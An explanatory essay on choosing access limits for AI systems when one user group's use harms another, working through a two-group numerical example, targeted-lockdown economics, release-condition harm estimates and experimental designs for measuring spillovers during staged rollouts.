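The part after the minus sign is the total harm from the exposure matrix, where n is a group's size, v its vulnerability and K an entry of the matrix. Widening group j's access slightly raises benefits only in group j, but it raises harm in every group that j's use exposes. The change is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit exceeds the extra harm, so at the best limit the two are equal:

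$$n_j B_j'(x_j) = \sum_i n_i v_i K_{ij}$$

$B_j'$ is the benefit per person of a little more access, and the right-hand side is the total harm in column j of the matrix. If the benefit still exceeds the harm at full access, the group should have no limit. If the benefit is smaller than the harm even at zero access, the group should have no access.

In the invented example with 900 people in group A and 100 more vulnerable people in group B, total harm was $1.3\,x_A + 1.045\,x_B$. Suppose the benefit to each person is $b(x - x^2/2)$, with $b = 0.005$ in A and $b = 0.02$ in B. The marginal benefit of access is then $b(1 - x)$, so the first uses are the most valuable and the last ones are worth almost nothing. The common unit for benefits and harms is the loss of one person's savings. Full access is worth $b/2$, or 0.01, to a member of B, as much as avoiding a 1% chance of losing their savings.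 It is worth a quarter of that to a member of A, who perhaps has other people to ask for help.

For A, the rule gives 900 × 0.005 × (1 − x) = 1.3, so the limit is 0.71. For B, it gives 100 × 0.02 × (1 − x) = 1.045, so the limit is 0.48. A developer that counted only the harm each group's use does to its own members would replace 1.3 with 0.9 and 1.045 with 1.0, and get limits of 0.80 and 0.50. Counting spillovers lowers A's limit more than B's because A's use does 0.4 of harm in B, while B's use does 0.045 in A.

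The total benefit minus harm is 0.91 with full access for everyone, 1.33 with the best single limit for both groups (0.64), 1.35 with separate limits that ignore spillovers, and 1.37 with the best separate limits. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from having any sensible limit. Separate limits add little here because B is ten times as vulnerable as A but also benefits four times as much, and these differences partly cancel.

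Users and companies would tend to choose the looser limits if left to themselves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys a capable AI system and may suffer a security breach. If a breach has probability p and costs the firm L, the expected damage to society is (1 + e)pL, where e is the loss to outsiders divided by the firm's own loss. The firm ignores the loss to outsiders and may deploy too much. By the same measure, e is 0.44 for group A and 0.045 for group B. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) finds a similar gap for individuals, who treat the risk to society as given because one person's use hardly changes it. It adds that some people use AI mainly to keep up with other users, so everyone might prefer less use overall even though nobody wants to cut back alone. A planner who asked people how much access was worth to them would then overestimate the benefit, because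 part of what they value is only not falling behind.

An access limit is also an indirect way to reduce harm. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, limits on deployment are a second-best remedy for a regulator who cannot get the firm to improve its defences. If banks could halve B's vulnerability in the example, say by delaying large payments to unfamiliar accounts, the best limits would rise to 0.76 for A and 0.73 for B, and the total would rise from 1.37 to 1.81 before subtracting the cost of the delays. That gain is far larger than any the developer could achieve by adjusting the limits alone.

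Intermediate limits such as 0.71 also depend on the shape of the benefit curve. Gubar, Policardo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Lockdown Policies driven by Socioeconomic Costs*, found that a government should impose a partial lockdown only if each further step costs more than the one before. If each step costs less, the best policy is a complete lockdown or none. Rising costs fit a chatbot whose users would give up their least valuable questions first. Falling costs may fit a school that can't plan lessons around a tool that works for half the pupils. If benefits in the example grew in proportion to access, with full access worth as much as before, A's benefit would be 2.25 against a harm of 1.3, and B's would be 1.0 against 1.045. The planner would then give A full access and B none, because B's harm would exceed its benefit by 0.045, which is exactly its spillover onto A.

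### A ceiling on the risk to one person

The total can be high while some people face a risk that nobody would ask them to accept. At limits of 0.71 and 0.48, a member of B has a 0.76% chance of losing their savings, ten times the chance for a member of A. The planner may therefore want a ceiling on the risk to any one person. Suppose it is 0.006, or 0.6%. For a member of B this means

$$0.01\,(0.4\,x_A + x_B) \le 0.006$$

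so B's exposure must not exceed 0.6. To find the best limits that satisfy this, the planner puts an extra price μ on each unit of B's exposure and raises the price until the exposure is low enough. A's access now costs 1.3 + 0.4μ instead of 1.3, and B's costs 1.045 + μ. The price that works is about 0.30, which gives limits of 0.68 for A and 0.33 for B.

Nearly all of the tightening applies to B. Its exposure has to drop by 0.162, and 0.151 of that comes from restricting B's own use. Lowering A's limit by 0.01 affects 900 people and reduces B's exposure by only 0.004, while lowering B's limit by the same amount affects 100 people and reduces B's exposure by 0.01. A planner who cares only about the total will therefore prefer lowering B's limit.

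### Is it fair to restrict the people one is protecting?

The planner could meet the same ceiling in other ways. The table compares them by each group's net benefit, which is the value of access minus the expected harm. Zero means the group is as well off as if the system didn't exist.

| Rule | Limit for A | Limit for B | Net benefit per 1,000 members of A | Net benefit per 1,000 members of B | Total for all 1,000 people |
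|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 0.71 | 0.48 | 1.56 | −0.35 | 1.37 |
| Ceiling, highest total | 0.68 | 0.33 | 1.55 | −0.54 | 1.34 |
| Ceiling, same limit for both groups | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| Ceiling, B keeps its limit | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

Even before the planner adds the ceiling, B is worse off than it would be without the system, because A's use harms B's members more than their own use helps them. Meeting the ceiling in the way that gives up the least total benefit makes B even worse off. For every 1,000 members of B, it prevents 1.6 losses of savings but removes access worth as much as preventing 1.8.

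Protecting B anyway needs a justification other than the sum of its members' benefits and harms. Members may not see the risk, or they may be children, for whom others normally decide. Losing one's savings is also hard to reverse, and a planner may reasonably refuse to offset it against many small conveniences. These are good reasons to set a limit for young children, but weaker reasons to set one for adults whom a developer has classed as vulnerable by age or postcode, since many of them are no easier to deceive than anyone else.

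Equal access appeals to people who think a group shouldn't lose a useful tool because of a risk that others partly create. It also avoids insulting people by treating them as incompetent, and the developer doesn't have to check who belongs to which group. However, it holds 900 people to a limit of 0.43 so that the other 100 can have the same limit. Under that limit, a member of B also gets four times as much benefit as a member of the other group and bears far more risk.

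A planner can also hold those who cause the spillover responsible for it, as with pollution. This is easiest to defend if the planner distinguishes the risk people take by using the system from the risk others impose on them. The planner could leave B's own choice mostly alone and limit only the risk that A's use adds for each member of B. If that added risk may not exceed 0.002, A's limit is 0.50, B can keep 0.48, and both groups are better off than without the system (1.35 and 0.49 per 1,000 members). The total is 1.27. A member of B still faces a risk of 0.68%, which is above the original ceiling, but most of it now comes from their own use.

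For adults, that seems a better rule than choosing the limits that give the highest total. It can't be the whole rule for children, because a child's use isn't a free choice in the same sense as an adult's. The remaining option is to compensate B's members. Without a ceiling, A's members gain about 40 times as much in total as B's members lose, so a small part of that gain could pay for fraud protection for everyone in B. Economists often count a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, but the losers benefit only if the compensation is actually paid.

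### Targeted lockdowns

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model*, solved a much larger version of the planner's problem for COVID-19. An SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered and follows the flows between these states. Theirs does so for three age groups, 20–49, 50–64 and 65 or over, which make up 53%, 26% and 21% of American adults. The disease kills 0.1%, 1% and 6% of those it infects in each group, and more when intensive care fills up. A vaccine arrives after a year and a half. New infections in group j occur at the rate

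$$\beta\,(1 - \theta L_j)\,S_j \sum_k \rho_{jk}\,\eta\,(1 - \theta L_k)\,I_k$$

Here S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people, β is the speed of transmission, η is the share of infected people who aren't isolated, and $\rho_{jk}$ is the rate of contact between groups j and k, similar to an entry of the exposure matrix. $L_j$ is the strictness of group j's lockdown from 0 to 1, so a higher $L_j$ corresponds to a lower access limit. With θ = 0.75, even a full lockdown leaves a quarter of a group's usual presence in public.

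The planner weighs deaths against lost output. Acemoglu and colleagues compared the best uniform lockdown with a semi-targeted one, which has one rule for people aged 65 or over and another for everyone else.

| Goal | Best uniform lockdown | Best semi-targeted lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep deaths to 0.1% of adults | Lose 25.9% of a year's GDP | Lose 17.6% |
| Keep losses to 10% of a year's GDP | 0.72% of adults die | 0.27% die |

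A third rule for the middle-aged added almost nothing. Under the uniform policy that keeps deaths to 0.1%, about four in five of the dead are 65 or over, so stricter protection for that group prevents most of the deaths that protection can prevent. It also lets the planner relax the rules for everybody else. Restricting people under 65 mainly serves to stop them from infecting the old, and a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old are much alike in that respect. The planner locked down older workers almost as strictly when the model gave them the same wage as younger ones, so their low earnings don't explain the stricter rule.

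The younger groups stay under a fairly long lockdown even in the semi-targeted policy, because they still meet the old. If total deaths are held at 0.1%, targeting lowers the death rate among the old from 0.38% to 0.27% but raises it among the middle-aged from 0.06% to 0.14%. If losses are instead held at 10% of GDP, targeting lowers the death rate in every group.

The relative benefit of targeting is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Marginal Revolution's *A multi-risk SIR model with optimally targeted lockdown* (2020) quotes the abstract of an earlier version, in which targeting cut deaths from 1.83% to 0.71% at a cost of 24.3% of GDP. The published baseline assumes slower spread and has much lower deaths and costs, but targeting cuts deaths by about 60% in both versions. In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model*, slides on the same work, the four economists call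 it "not a literal policy prescription" but a search for the areas where policy could gain most.

The reasoning about when a separate rule is worth having carries over to AI. A separate rule is worth a lot when harm is concentrated in one group that the rule-maker can identify, and a simple division into two groups may capture nearly all of the gain. But a lockdown of the old reduces both how much they infect others and how often others infect them, which is why $L_j$ appears in front of the sum. An access limit reduces only a group's effect on others. Barring B completely leaves its members' exposure to A's use at 0.4, whereas a limit that worked like the lockdown would cut it to 0.1. Strict limits on the vulnerable group therefore achieve less with AI than they did in this model, and more of the reduction in harm has to come from limits on A.

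Other assumptions also fit AI poorly. Most spillovers from AI don't multiply from person to person as infections do, and being scammed doesn't make anyone immune to scams. The planner in the model knows that a vaccine will end the restrictions in 546 days, but a developer has no such date. Age is easy to verify and death rates by age were fairly well known, whereas hardly anyone has measured vulnerability to AI. One further weakness that Acemoglu and colleagues point out also applies to AI. People change their behaviour when the rules change, and a protective measure can backfire if those at high risk become less careful.

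The strictest limit may belong on a group other than the one where the harm is. In *Optimal Lockdown for Pandemic Control*, Ma, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) used travel data for the 62 counties of New York State to find the cheapest lockdown that would make infections shrink at a given rate. In April 2020 the epidemic was concentrated in New York City, but the best policy was stricter outside the city, because restricting the smaller populations nearby was a cheaper way to slow the spread. The strictness for each county depended heavily on the assumed properties of the disease, but the city's lockdown was milder under all three sets of assumptions.

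Ma and colleagues also built a form of fairness into the cost of a lockdown. The cost is proportional to 1/z − 1, where z is the share of activity that remains in a county. It is one unit when activity falls to a half, nine when it falls to a tenth, and infinite when the county closes completely. The planner therefore avoids putting the whole burden on a few places. A developer could do the same by treating each group's first bit of access as very valuable, which makes sense for a tool that people need for schoolwork or for dealing with public offices.

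### Expected harm under different release conditions

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a calculation for real AI models in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted to convert the thresholds in companies' safety policies to a common unit, the expected yearly harm that a model adds. For cyberattacks, they took an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided it among ten kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to operations by states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attacks that AI adds by the chance of success and the damage per success. For phishing, they started from 80 million attempts and assumed that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more, that 12% of the added attempts would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000. The added harm from phishing then comes to $19.2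 billion.

The ten kinds of harm together add $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. To compare release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiplied each kind of harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access.

| Release condition | Exposure factor, from least to most skilled attackers | Added harm per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
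|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Interface for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users rises with skill because a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than an amateur can. Vetting therefore reduces the share of harm from amateur phishing and malware from 39% with public access to 8%, and about half of the remaining harm comes from criminals who break into large companies. A developer that has introduced vetting should screen applicants mainly for these criminals.

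Anterola and colleagues use the comparison to set a ceiling on exposure. If society accepts at most $1 billion of added harm a year, exposure must fall to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of what public access allows. They calculate exposure by multiplying four factors: the share of attackers who get in, the share of the capability they get, how much they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them. They then add leakage. Several mediocre controls can therefore reduce exposure substantially when combined, but they don't reduce the part that comes from leaks. Suppose a quarter of attackers get in, with half the capability and half the usual speed, and monitoring misses a fifth of them. The product is 1.25%, which is below the ceiling. If leaks add another 0.5%, exposure is 1.75%, which is above it.

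These results are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves, without citing any measurement, and write that nobody should base a release decision on the figures without independent validation. Open weights come out twice as harmful as a public interface only because the factor was set to 2. The $1 billion ceiling comes from a California law about single incidents, but the results are yearly totals made up mostly of small crimes. The total also includes $49.9 billion that would remain even if the model could not complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, the skill that prompted much of the concern about Mythos.

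Their only firm conclusion is that harm from a public interface exceeds $1 billion. This holds for every value in their range for the cost of cybercrime. It also holds if defensive AI cancels 75% of the harm from less skilled attackers, which still leaves $30.7 billion. Their conclusion about vetted access is much less certain. It would change if the exposure factors were a little over three times as high, and nobody has published the data on false identities and stolen accounts that could rule this out.

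The calculation addresses only part of the planner's problem, because it leaves out the benefits to users and nearly all the benefits to defenders. It also adds up the harm to all victims, so a developer can't use it to work out whether hospitals or pensioners bear most of it, or whose access to restrict in order to protect them.

### Sorting by capability and identity

Most published access schemes set a tier for each system or user and don't try to balance benefits against harms. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers, which regulators rather than developers would administer. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and every use would be recorded.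 A regulator would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier.

They also state the idea as a formula. The permitted breadth of access is the largest X for which the expected risk R stays within a tolerance:

$$\max\{X : R \le R_{\max}\}$$

This is a ceiling on one overall risk. The formula doesn't count what people lose through a restriction or how one user group affects another. A simple generator of cartoon videos would probably be placed in the open tier even though toddlers watch the videos, because it has no dangerous skills and acts only when asked. The exception would be if the regulator treated it as a system for mass communication.

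Other schemes limit access by type of request as well as by user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that restricting a whole model to a small group also withholds its harmless uses. A developer can instead offer two versions, with and without a dangerous capability, or give everyone the same model and check for permission only when a request needs that capability. Shevlane adds that such a control need not be built into the model. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who intend to diagnose patients. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests testing which restrictions, such as rate limits or removing certain tools, change a model's cyber skills most. In the planner's terms, the developer should use the restriction that prevents the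 most harm for each unit of benefit lost.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, applies the version with permission checks to biology. A vaccine researcher might ask an ordinary question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, but the same question would be worrying from somebody who wants to build a weapon. The text doesn't show who is asking, so a system that judges only the text will refuse some researchers and help some attackers. Wybitul would let everybody ask about basic biology, require an identity check for gene-editing protocols, and require a biosafety certificate for questions like the one about the virus. An identity check costs under $2 per user. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests.

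The proposal is untested, and its title overstates what it would achieve. A certificate shows that a person has had training but is little evidence of what they want. Researchers in countries that issue no such certificate would lose access, and the developer would hold records linking real names to sensitive questions. Wybitul acknowledges the last two problems and suggests manual approval and privacy protections.

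All these schemes sort people by the harm they might do to others, whereas age limits sort them by the harm they might suffer. The planner's rule needs both kinds of sorting, because the harm in a group's column includes harm its members do to themselves. But no certificate identifies adults who are easy to scam, and few people would apply for one if it existed.

### What happens when the numbers are wrong

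Since hardly any of the inputs have been measured, a good limit has to work well even when the estimates are wrong. Suppose that the developer in the two-group example believes A's use adds 0.4 to the exposure of each member of B, but the true figure is 0.8. The developer would then set A's limit at 0.71, when the best limit is 0.62. This mistake loses less than 2% of the achievable total, because near the best limit a little more access brings almost as much benefit as harm.

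The ceiling is far more sensitive to this error. Limits of 0.68 and 0.33 were meant to keep the risk to a member of B at 0.6%, but the true risk is 0.87%. Keeping it at 0.6% would require limits of 0.52 and 0.19. A developer that adopts these stricter limits as a precaution, and then learns that the spillover was 0.4 after all, has given up about 11% of the total. That loss is probably worth accepting if the ceiling is a promise to the people in B rather than a rough aim.

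Errors about benefits can matter more than errors about spillovers. With b = 0.01, the best limit for B falls from 0.48 to zero if access is worth half as much to B as the developer thinks. Safety research concentrates on harm, but in this case the developer could estimate the harm perfectly and still not know whether B should have any access.

Sorting errors affect the groups unevenly when one is much larger than the other. Suppose a check puts 5% of each group in the wrong one. Then 45 members of A end up under B's limit and 5 members of B under A's. Almost a third of the 140 people under B's stricter limit actually belong to A. With the ceiling in place, each of those 45 loses about 39% of the benefit that access would have given them.

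The 5 members of B whom the developer mistakes for members of A are in more danger. If people's exposure from their own group's use comes entirely from what they do themselves, these five have a 0.96% chance of losing their savings, well above the 0.6% ceiling. Adjusting the limits hardly helps. Without the ceiling, the best limits for the two mixed groups are 0.71 and 0.50, almost the same as with perfect sorting. Protecting these five requires a measure that works whichever group the developer thinks they are in, such as showing every user a warning about suspicious payments.

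## How can spillovers be measured during a rollout?

The limits in the two-group example depended on a spillover that the developer could only guess. The developer may be able to measure it during a staged rollout, because for a while some people have the system and others don't. Comparing people who have the system with people who don't, which is how companies usually test a new feature, leaves the spillover out.

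### What a comparison of users and non-users misses

Suppose a developer gives a writing assistant to a random share p of a city's residents, including some scammers. Each month, the number of people per 1,000 who lose money to a scam is

$$2 + 3z + 4p$$

where z is 1 for a person with access and 0 for a person without. Two people per 1,000 would lose money anyway. Having access adds 3, perhaps because users trust the assistant's opinion of a suspicious message. Other people's access adds up to 4, because more scammers can write convincing messages.

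At p = 0.1, there are 5.4 victims per 1,000 users and 2.4 per 1,000 non-users, a difference of 3. Full release would raise the rate from 2 to 9 per 1,000, an increase of 7. The comparison misses the other 4 because the extra scam messages reach both groups and cancel out in the subtraction. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

The comparison's estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the assistant mainly helped banks catch scammers, so that the last term was −4p, full release would prevent one loss per 1,000 people, but the comparison would still show 3 more losses per 1,000.

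Widening access makes the spillover visible. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the number of victims per 1,000 non-users rises from 2.4 to 3.2, although their own access hasn't changed. An increase of 20 percentage points in access added 0.8, so going from no access to full access would add 4 if the relationship is linear and nothing else changed in the city in the meantime.

### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

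Statisticians call this problem *interference*, meaning that one participant's outcome depends on what others receive. It is familiar in vaccine research because a vaccinated person also protects the people around them. Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects for such cases, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates them. The table applies these effects to the scams. One city gives access to a share p of its residents, and another gives it to nobody.

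| Effect | Who is compared | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in the city with access | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Indirect | Non-users in the city with access, and residents of the other city | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | Users in the city with access, and residents of the other city | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Overall | All residents of the city with access, and residents of the other city | 0.7 | 2.1 |

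The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. A planner needs the overall effect, because it counts everybody. In a city of a million people, 10% access causes 700 extra losses a month. Users suffer 340 of them and non-users 360. Each non-user is affected less on average, but there are nine times as many of them. A developer that studied only its users would miss more than half of the harm.

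At full access, the total and overall effects are both 7. This is the *full-release effect*, the difference between everyone having access and nobody having it. Papers on online experiments call it the total treatment effect.

When groups differ, each pair of groups has its own indirect effect. The effect of adults' unrestricted access on a child is the adult-to-child entry in the exposure matrix multiplied by the child's vulnerability. If an experiment records only harm, it measures this product and can't separate exposure from vulnerability.

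### Randomising whole clusters

One way to measure the full-release effect is to give access to everybody in some randomly chosen cities and to nobody in others. The cities with access have 9 victims per 1,000 and the others have 2. Schools or circles of friends can serve as the *clusters* instead of cities, as long as people affect only others in their own cluster. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this condition partial interference.

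Scam messages cross city borders, so the condition will rarely hold exactly. If a fraction w of the messages a person receives come from their own city and the rest come equally from everywhere, the comparison gives 3 + 4w. At w = 0.5 that is 5, which is better than 3 but still short of 7.

Displacement can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) gives the example of an urban renewal programme that diverts capital from other towns. Suppose a developer restricts the assistant in half of the cities. The number of scam victims there falls from 9 to 5 per 1,000 people, but some scammers move to the other cities and raise the number there from 9 to 10. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the restriction prevented 5 victims per 1,000 people, when it prevented 4 in the restricted cities and an average of 1.5 across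 all cities.

Two trials at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, give an idea of how much the design can matter. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both tested the same changes meant to make users share more videos, such as a new order of icons in the sharing panel. The trials ran side by side on a 2% sample of users. One assigned the changes to users individually, and the other to whole clusters of users who often interact. An algorithm had divided about 370 million users into 73,340 such clusters.

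| Increase over the control group | Assignment by user | Assignment by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Share of users who shared anything | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Share of users who sent any message | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The estimated effect on sharing was more than three times as large when the platform picked clusters of users rather than individuals. Min and colleagues explain that people who receive a video tend to share something back, so the effect builds up among friends who all have the changes. Users picked individually have few such friends.

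Even the 26.6% estimate may be too low for a full launch. Min and colleagues report that when they assigned users by cluster, 90.4% of what treated users shared with other participants stayed within the treatment group, compared with 49.7% when they assigned users individually. But these percentages exclude sharing with friends outside the trial. Only 44.7% of all sharing stayed within clusters, and the trial covered one in fifty users, so much of the rest probably went to people who didn't have the changes.

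In this trial, a company evaluated its own method, and the sharing it measured is not a harm. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether there was a significant effect on how many users were still active a week later when users were assigned individually. Still, the trial is evidence from a real platform that individual assignment can miss most of an effect.

Randomising by cluster makes estimates less precise. Residents of one city resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand people from across the country. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) notes that randomising larger units avoids spillovers but substantially reduces statistical power. After 28 days of an experiment at Kuaishou, the simple comparison between clusters gave a range of −0.32% to 0.66% for the effect on retention.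 Adjusting for users' earlier behaviour narrowed the range to between 0.00% and 0.24%. A developer could adjust incident rates in the same way, but would need data from before the rollout.

A school may work as a cluster for a homework chatbot, because pupils mostly copy from classmates. But some systems have no usable clusters. AI-generated cartoons reach toddlers everywhere, regardless of where the producers live, so there is no unexposed city for comparison.

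### Randomising the share with access

When a whole city has access, it has no non-users in whom to measure the indirect effect. A *saturation design* solves this by randomising twice. The developer first randomly assigns each city a share, say 0, 10%, 30% or 60%, and then gives access to that share of its residents, chosen at random. Comparing users with non-users inside a city gives the direct effect, and comparing non-users across cities with different shares gives the indirect effect.

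The design also does not need either assumption behind the earlier calculation. If the relationship is linear, the four kinds of city should have 2, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.4 victims per 1,000 non-users. If they have 2, 2, 2.1 and 4.4 instead, the spillover starts above 30%. A nationwide rise in scams would affect all the cities, so it would not distort the comparison between them.

*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes such a trial in Honduras. The researchers randomly assigned each village a "dosage", the share of households to treat, and then randomly chose the households. They assumed that families could influence each other within a village but not between villages, and that the share of households treated mattered rather than which ones. The Chinese hospital experiment with a medical chatbot also randomised twice, first physicians and then patients. Economists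 use saturation experiments to measure displacement, according to *Interference and Spillover Effects*, a chapter of an online textbook.

Such trials are rare in vaccine research, as *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* points out. They need many separate clusters, which a social network may not provide. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* explains that if each person is affected by their direct contacts, the sets of contacts overlap, so a researcher can't give each set its own share.

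A developer could open some cities to group A, some to group B and some to both. In the earlier example, a member of B has a 1.4% chance of losing their savings where both groups have access and a 1.0% chance where only B does. A trial with about 12,000 members of B in each of these two kinds of city would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. B's use raises the risk to a member of A from 0.100% to 0.105%, and detecting that would take more than 6 million members of A in each kind of city. Both sample sizes would need to be larger because people in the same city tend to be similar. A trial of realistic size could therefore measure the effect of A's use on B, but could only put an upper limit on the effect of B's use on A.

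### Using the stages themselves

A developer that can't randomise cities can still compare one stage with the next. The main danger is that other things also change between stages. If scams rise by 0.4 per 1,000 between the 10% and 30% stages for seasonal reasons, the rate among non-users goes up by 1.2 instead of 0.8, and the estimated spillover is 6 instead of 4. In medicine, a *stepped-wedge* trial addresses this problem by starting the treatment in different places at different times, so that each month researchers can compare places that have it with places still waiting.

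Xiong and colleagues calculated what share of places should have the treatment in each period to give the most precise estimate. In period t of T, the best share is (2t − 1)/(2T). With five periods, this means 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The formula applies when places don't affect each other and the treatment affects only the current period. If its effects carry over into later periods, the best schedule starts and ends more slowly. Neither schedule is designed for safety, so a cautious developer will want to begin with far fewer than 10% of people, and will learn less from its first stage.

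*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) proposes giving access to a growing random share x of the population and recording the average outcome F(x) across everybody, including non-users. This method doesn't require clusters or information about who affects whom. In the scam example, the average is 2 per 1,000 before the rollout and 2.7 at 10% access. A straight line through these two points reaches 9 at full access, which gives the correct full-release effect of 7 per 1,000.

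The line is straight in this example because each person's access has a separate effect. Cortez and colleagues also allow for effects that occur only when everyone in a small set of people has access. For instance, a false story might convince someone only if two particular friends both send AI-written versions of it. At access x, the chance that both friends have access is x², and the chance that k particular people all have access is $x^k$. If no such set has more than β people, F is a polynomial of degree β, and the developer can determine it from β + 1 measurements, one before the rollout and one at each of β stages.

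Suppose F(x) = 2 + 3x + 4x², so that full release again adds 7. The average is 2 before the rollout, 2.34 at 10% access and 2.76 at 20%. A straight line through the first and last of these figures would put the full-release effect at only 3.8. A curve through all three gives the right answer:

$$35\,F(0) - 80\,F(0.1) + 45\,F(0.2) = 7$$

The large weights make this estimate sensitive to chance variation. If chance raised the middle figure from 2.34 to 2.39, the estimate would drop from 7 to 3. Cortez and colleagues show that the variance grows with $(\beta/p)^{2\beta}$, where p is the share with access at the last stage, so the typical error grows with its square root, $(\beta/p)^{\beta}$.

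| Share with access at the last stage | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 100 | 3,375 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 | 216 |

A developer that stops at 20% can therefore extrapolate a straight line, but would need an enormous population to extrapolate a more complicated curve. Cortez and colleagues advise choosing a low β when in doubt, which keeps the variance down but may leave a bias, such as the 3.8 in the example.

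The polynomial assumption generally rules out thresholds and ceilings. A person may react only after many of their contacts have changed, or AI-generated cartoons may fill a toddler's half hour of viewing long before every adult has the generator. In either case the curve can bend beyond the last stage, where no measurement exists. The method also assumes that effects stay the same over time and that people get access in random order, which is not the case if the first 10% are the enthusiasts who sign up in the first week. So far, Cortez and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated data.

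The same group later reduced the extrapolation by concentrating access in one part of the population (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025, *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*). A developer that can give access to 10% of people might select a fifth of the population and open the system to half of that fifth, so that it extrapolates from 50% instead of 10%. This introduces some bias, because people in the selected part have contacts outside it.

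Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated outcomes on a real network of Amazon products that customers buy together, with β = 3 and 10% of products treated. The mean squared error was 38 when they spread treatment over the whole network, 0.32 when they concentrated it in a random selection of products, and about 0.22 when they concentrated it in clusters of products with similar features. It fell to 0.024 when they built the clusters from the full network and treated every product in the selected clusters, which is ordinary cluster randomisation. With β = 1, concentrating treatment brought no improvement. A developer that knows who interacts with whom may therefore do best with clusters, and the methods that ignore the network are for developers without that knowledge.

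### Choosing between models of spillover

Extrapolation always relies on a model of how people affect each other, and several models may be plausible. The risk of being scammed could depend on the share of the city with access, the share of a person's own contacts with access, or neither. In *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023) use the stages to choose a model. They leave out each stage in turn, fit each model to the other stages, and measure how well it predicts the outcomes in the omitted stage. They keep the model with the smallest average squared error. A model without spillovers predicts the same rate for non-users at every stage, so it does badly if that rate climbs from 2.4 to 3.2.

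The method was tested on simulated experiments with 1,000 participants and five stages, ending with half of the participants treated. It had to pick the right model out of three, and it picked a wrong one in 12.6% of runs when the stages grew in equal steps and in 15.0% when the steps were unequal. When half of the participants had the treatment in every period, so that nothing varied between stages, it picked a wrong model in about 81% of runs.

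Varying the share with access therefore helps a great deal, but leaving out whole stages may not be the best way to use that variation. Standard cross-validation, which leaves out random participants instead, went wrong in 15.2% and 19.6% of runs in the same two tests. In another test, it went wrong in 11.0% of runs, compared with 19.6% for the new method.

The method can also help choose β, which Cortez and colleagues left open. In simulations where the true value was 2, it usually selected 2, and did so more often in larger populations.

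Model selection can only choose among the models proposed. If a spillover begins when 51% of people have access and the rollout stops at 50%, no model will detect it. Boyarsky and colleagues advise always including a model without spillovers. If that model is selected despite strong reasons to expect spillovers, the other models probably describe the spillovers badly. Each stage must also last long enough for the full effect to appear. For example, a two-week stage is too short to measure the effect of a scam that takes two months to empty an account.

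### When some accounts belong to AI agents

A developer that counts outcomes per account may be averaging over both people and software. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the effect on people when the platform can't tell which accounts are human and doesn't know who interacts with whom. The method needs only a probability that each account is human, for example from a bot detector.

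A simplified version of the method uses two sets of accounts, one 80% human and the other 20% human, with agents making up the rest. If the effect is h on people and a on agents, the average effect is 0.8h + 0.2a in the first set and 0.2h + 0.8a in the second. Suppose the measured averages are 0.32 and −0.23. Solving the two equations gives about 0.50 for people and −0.41 for agents. The full method also tracks how the averages change from round to round as more accounts get the treatment, which lets it account for spillovers and project what would happen to people if every account had the treatment or none did.

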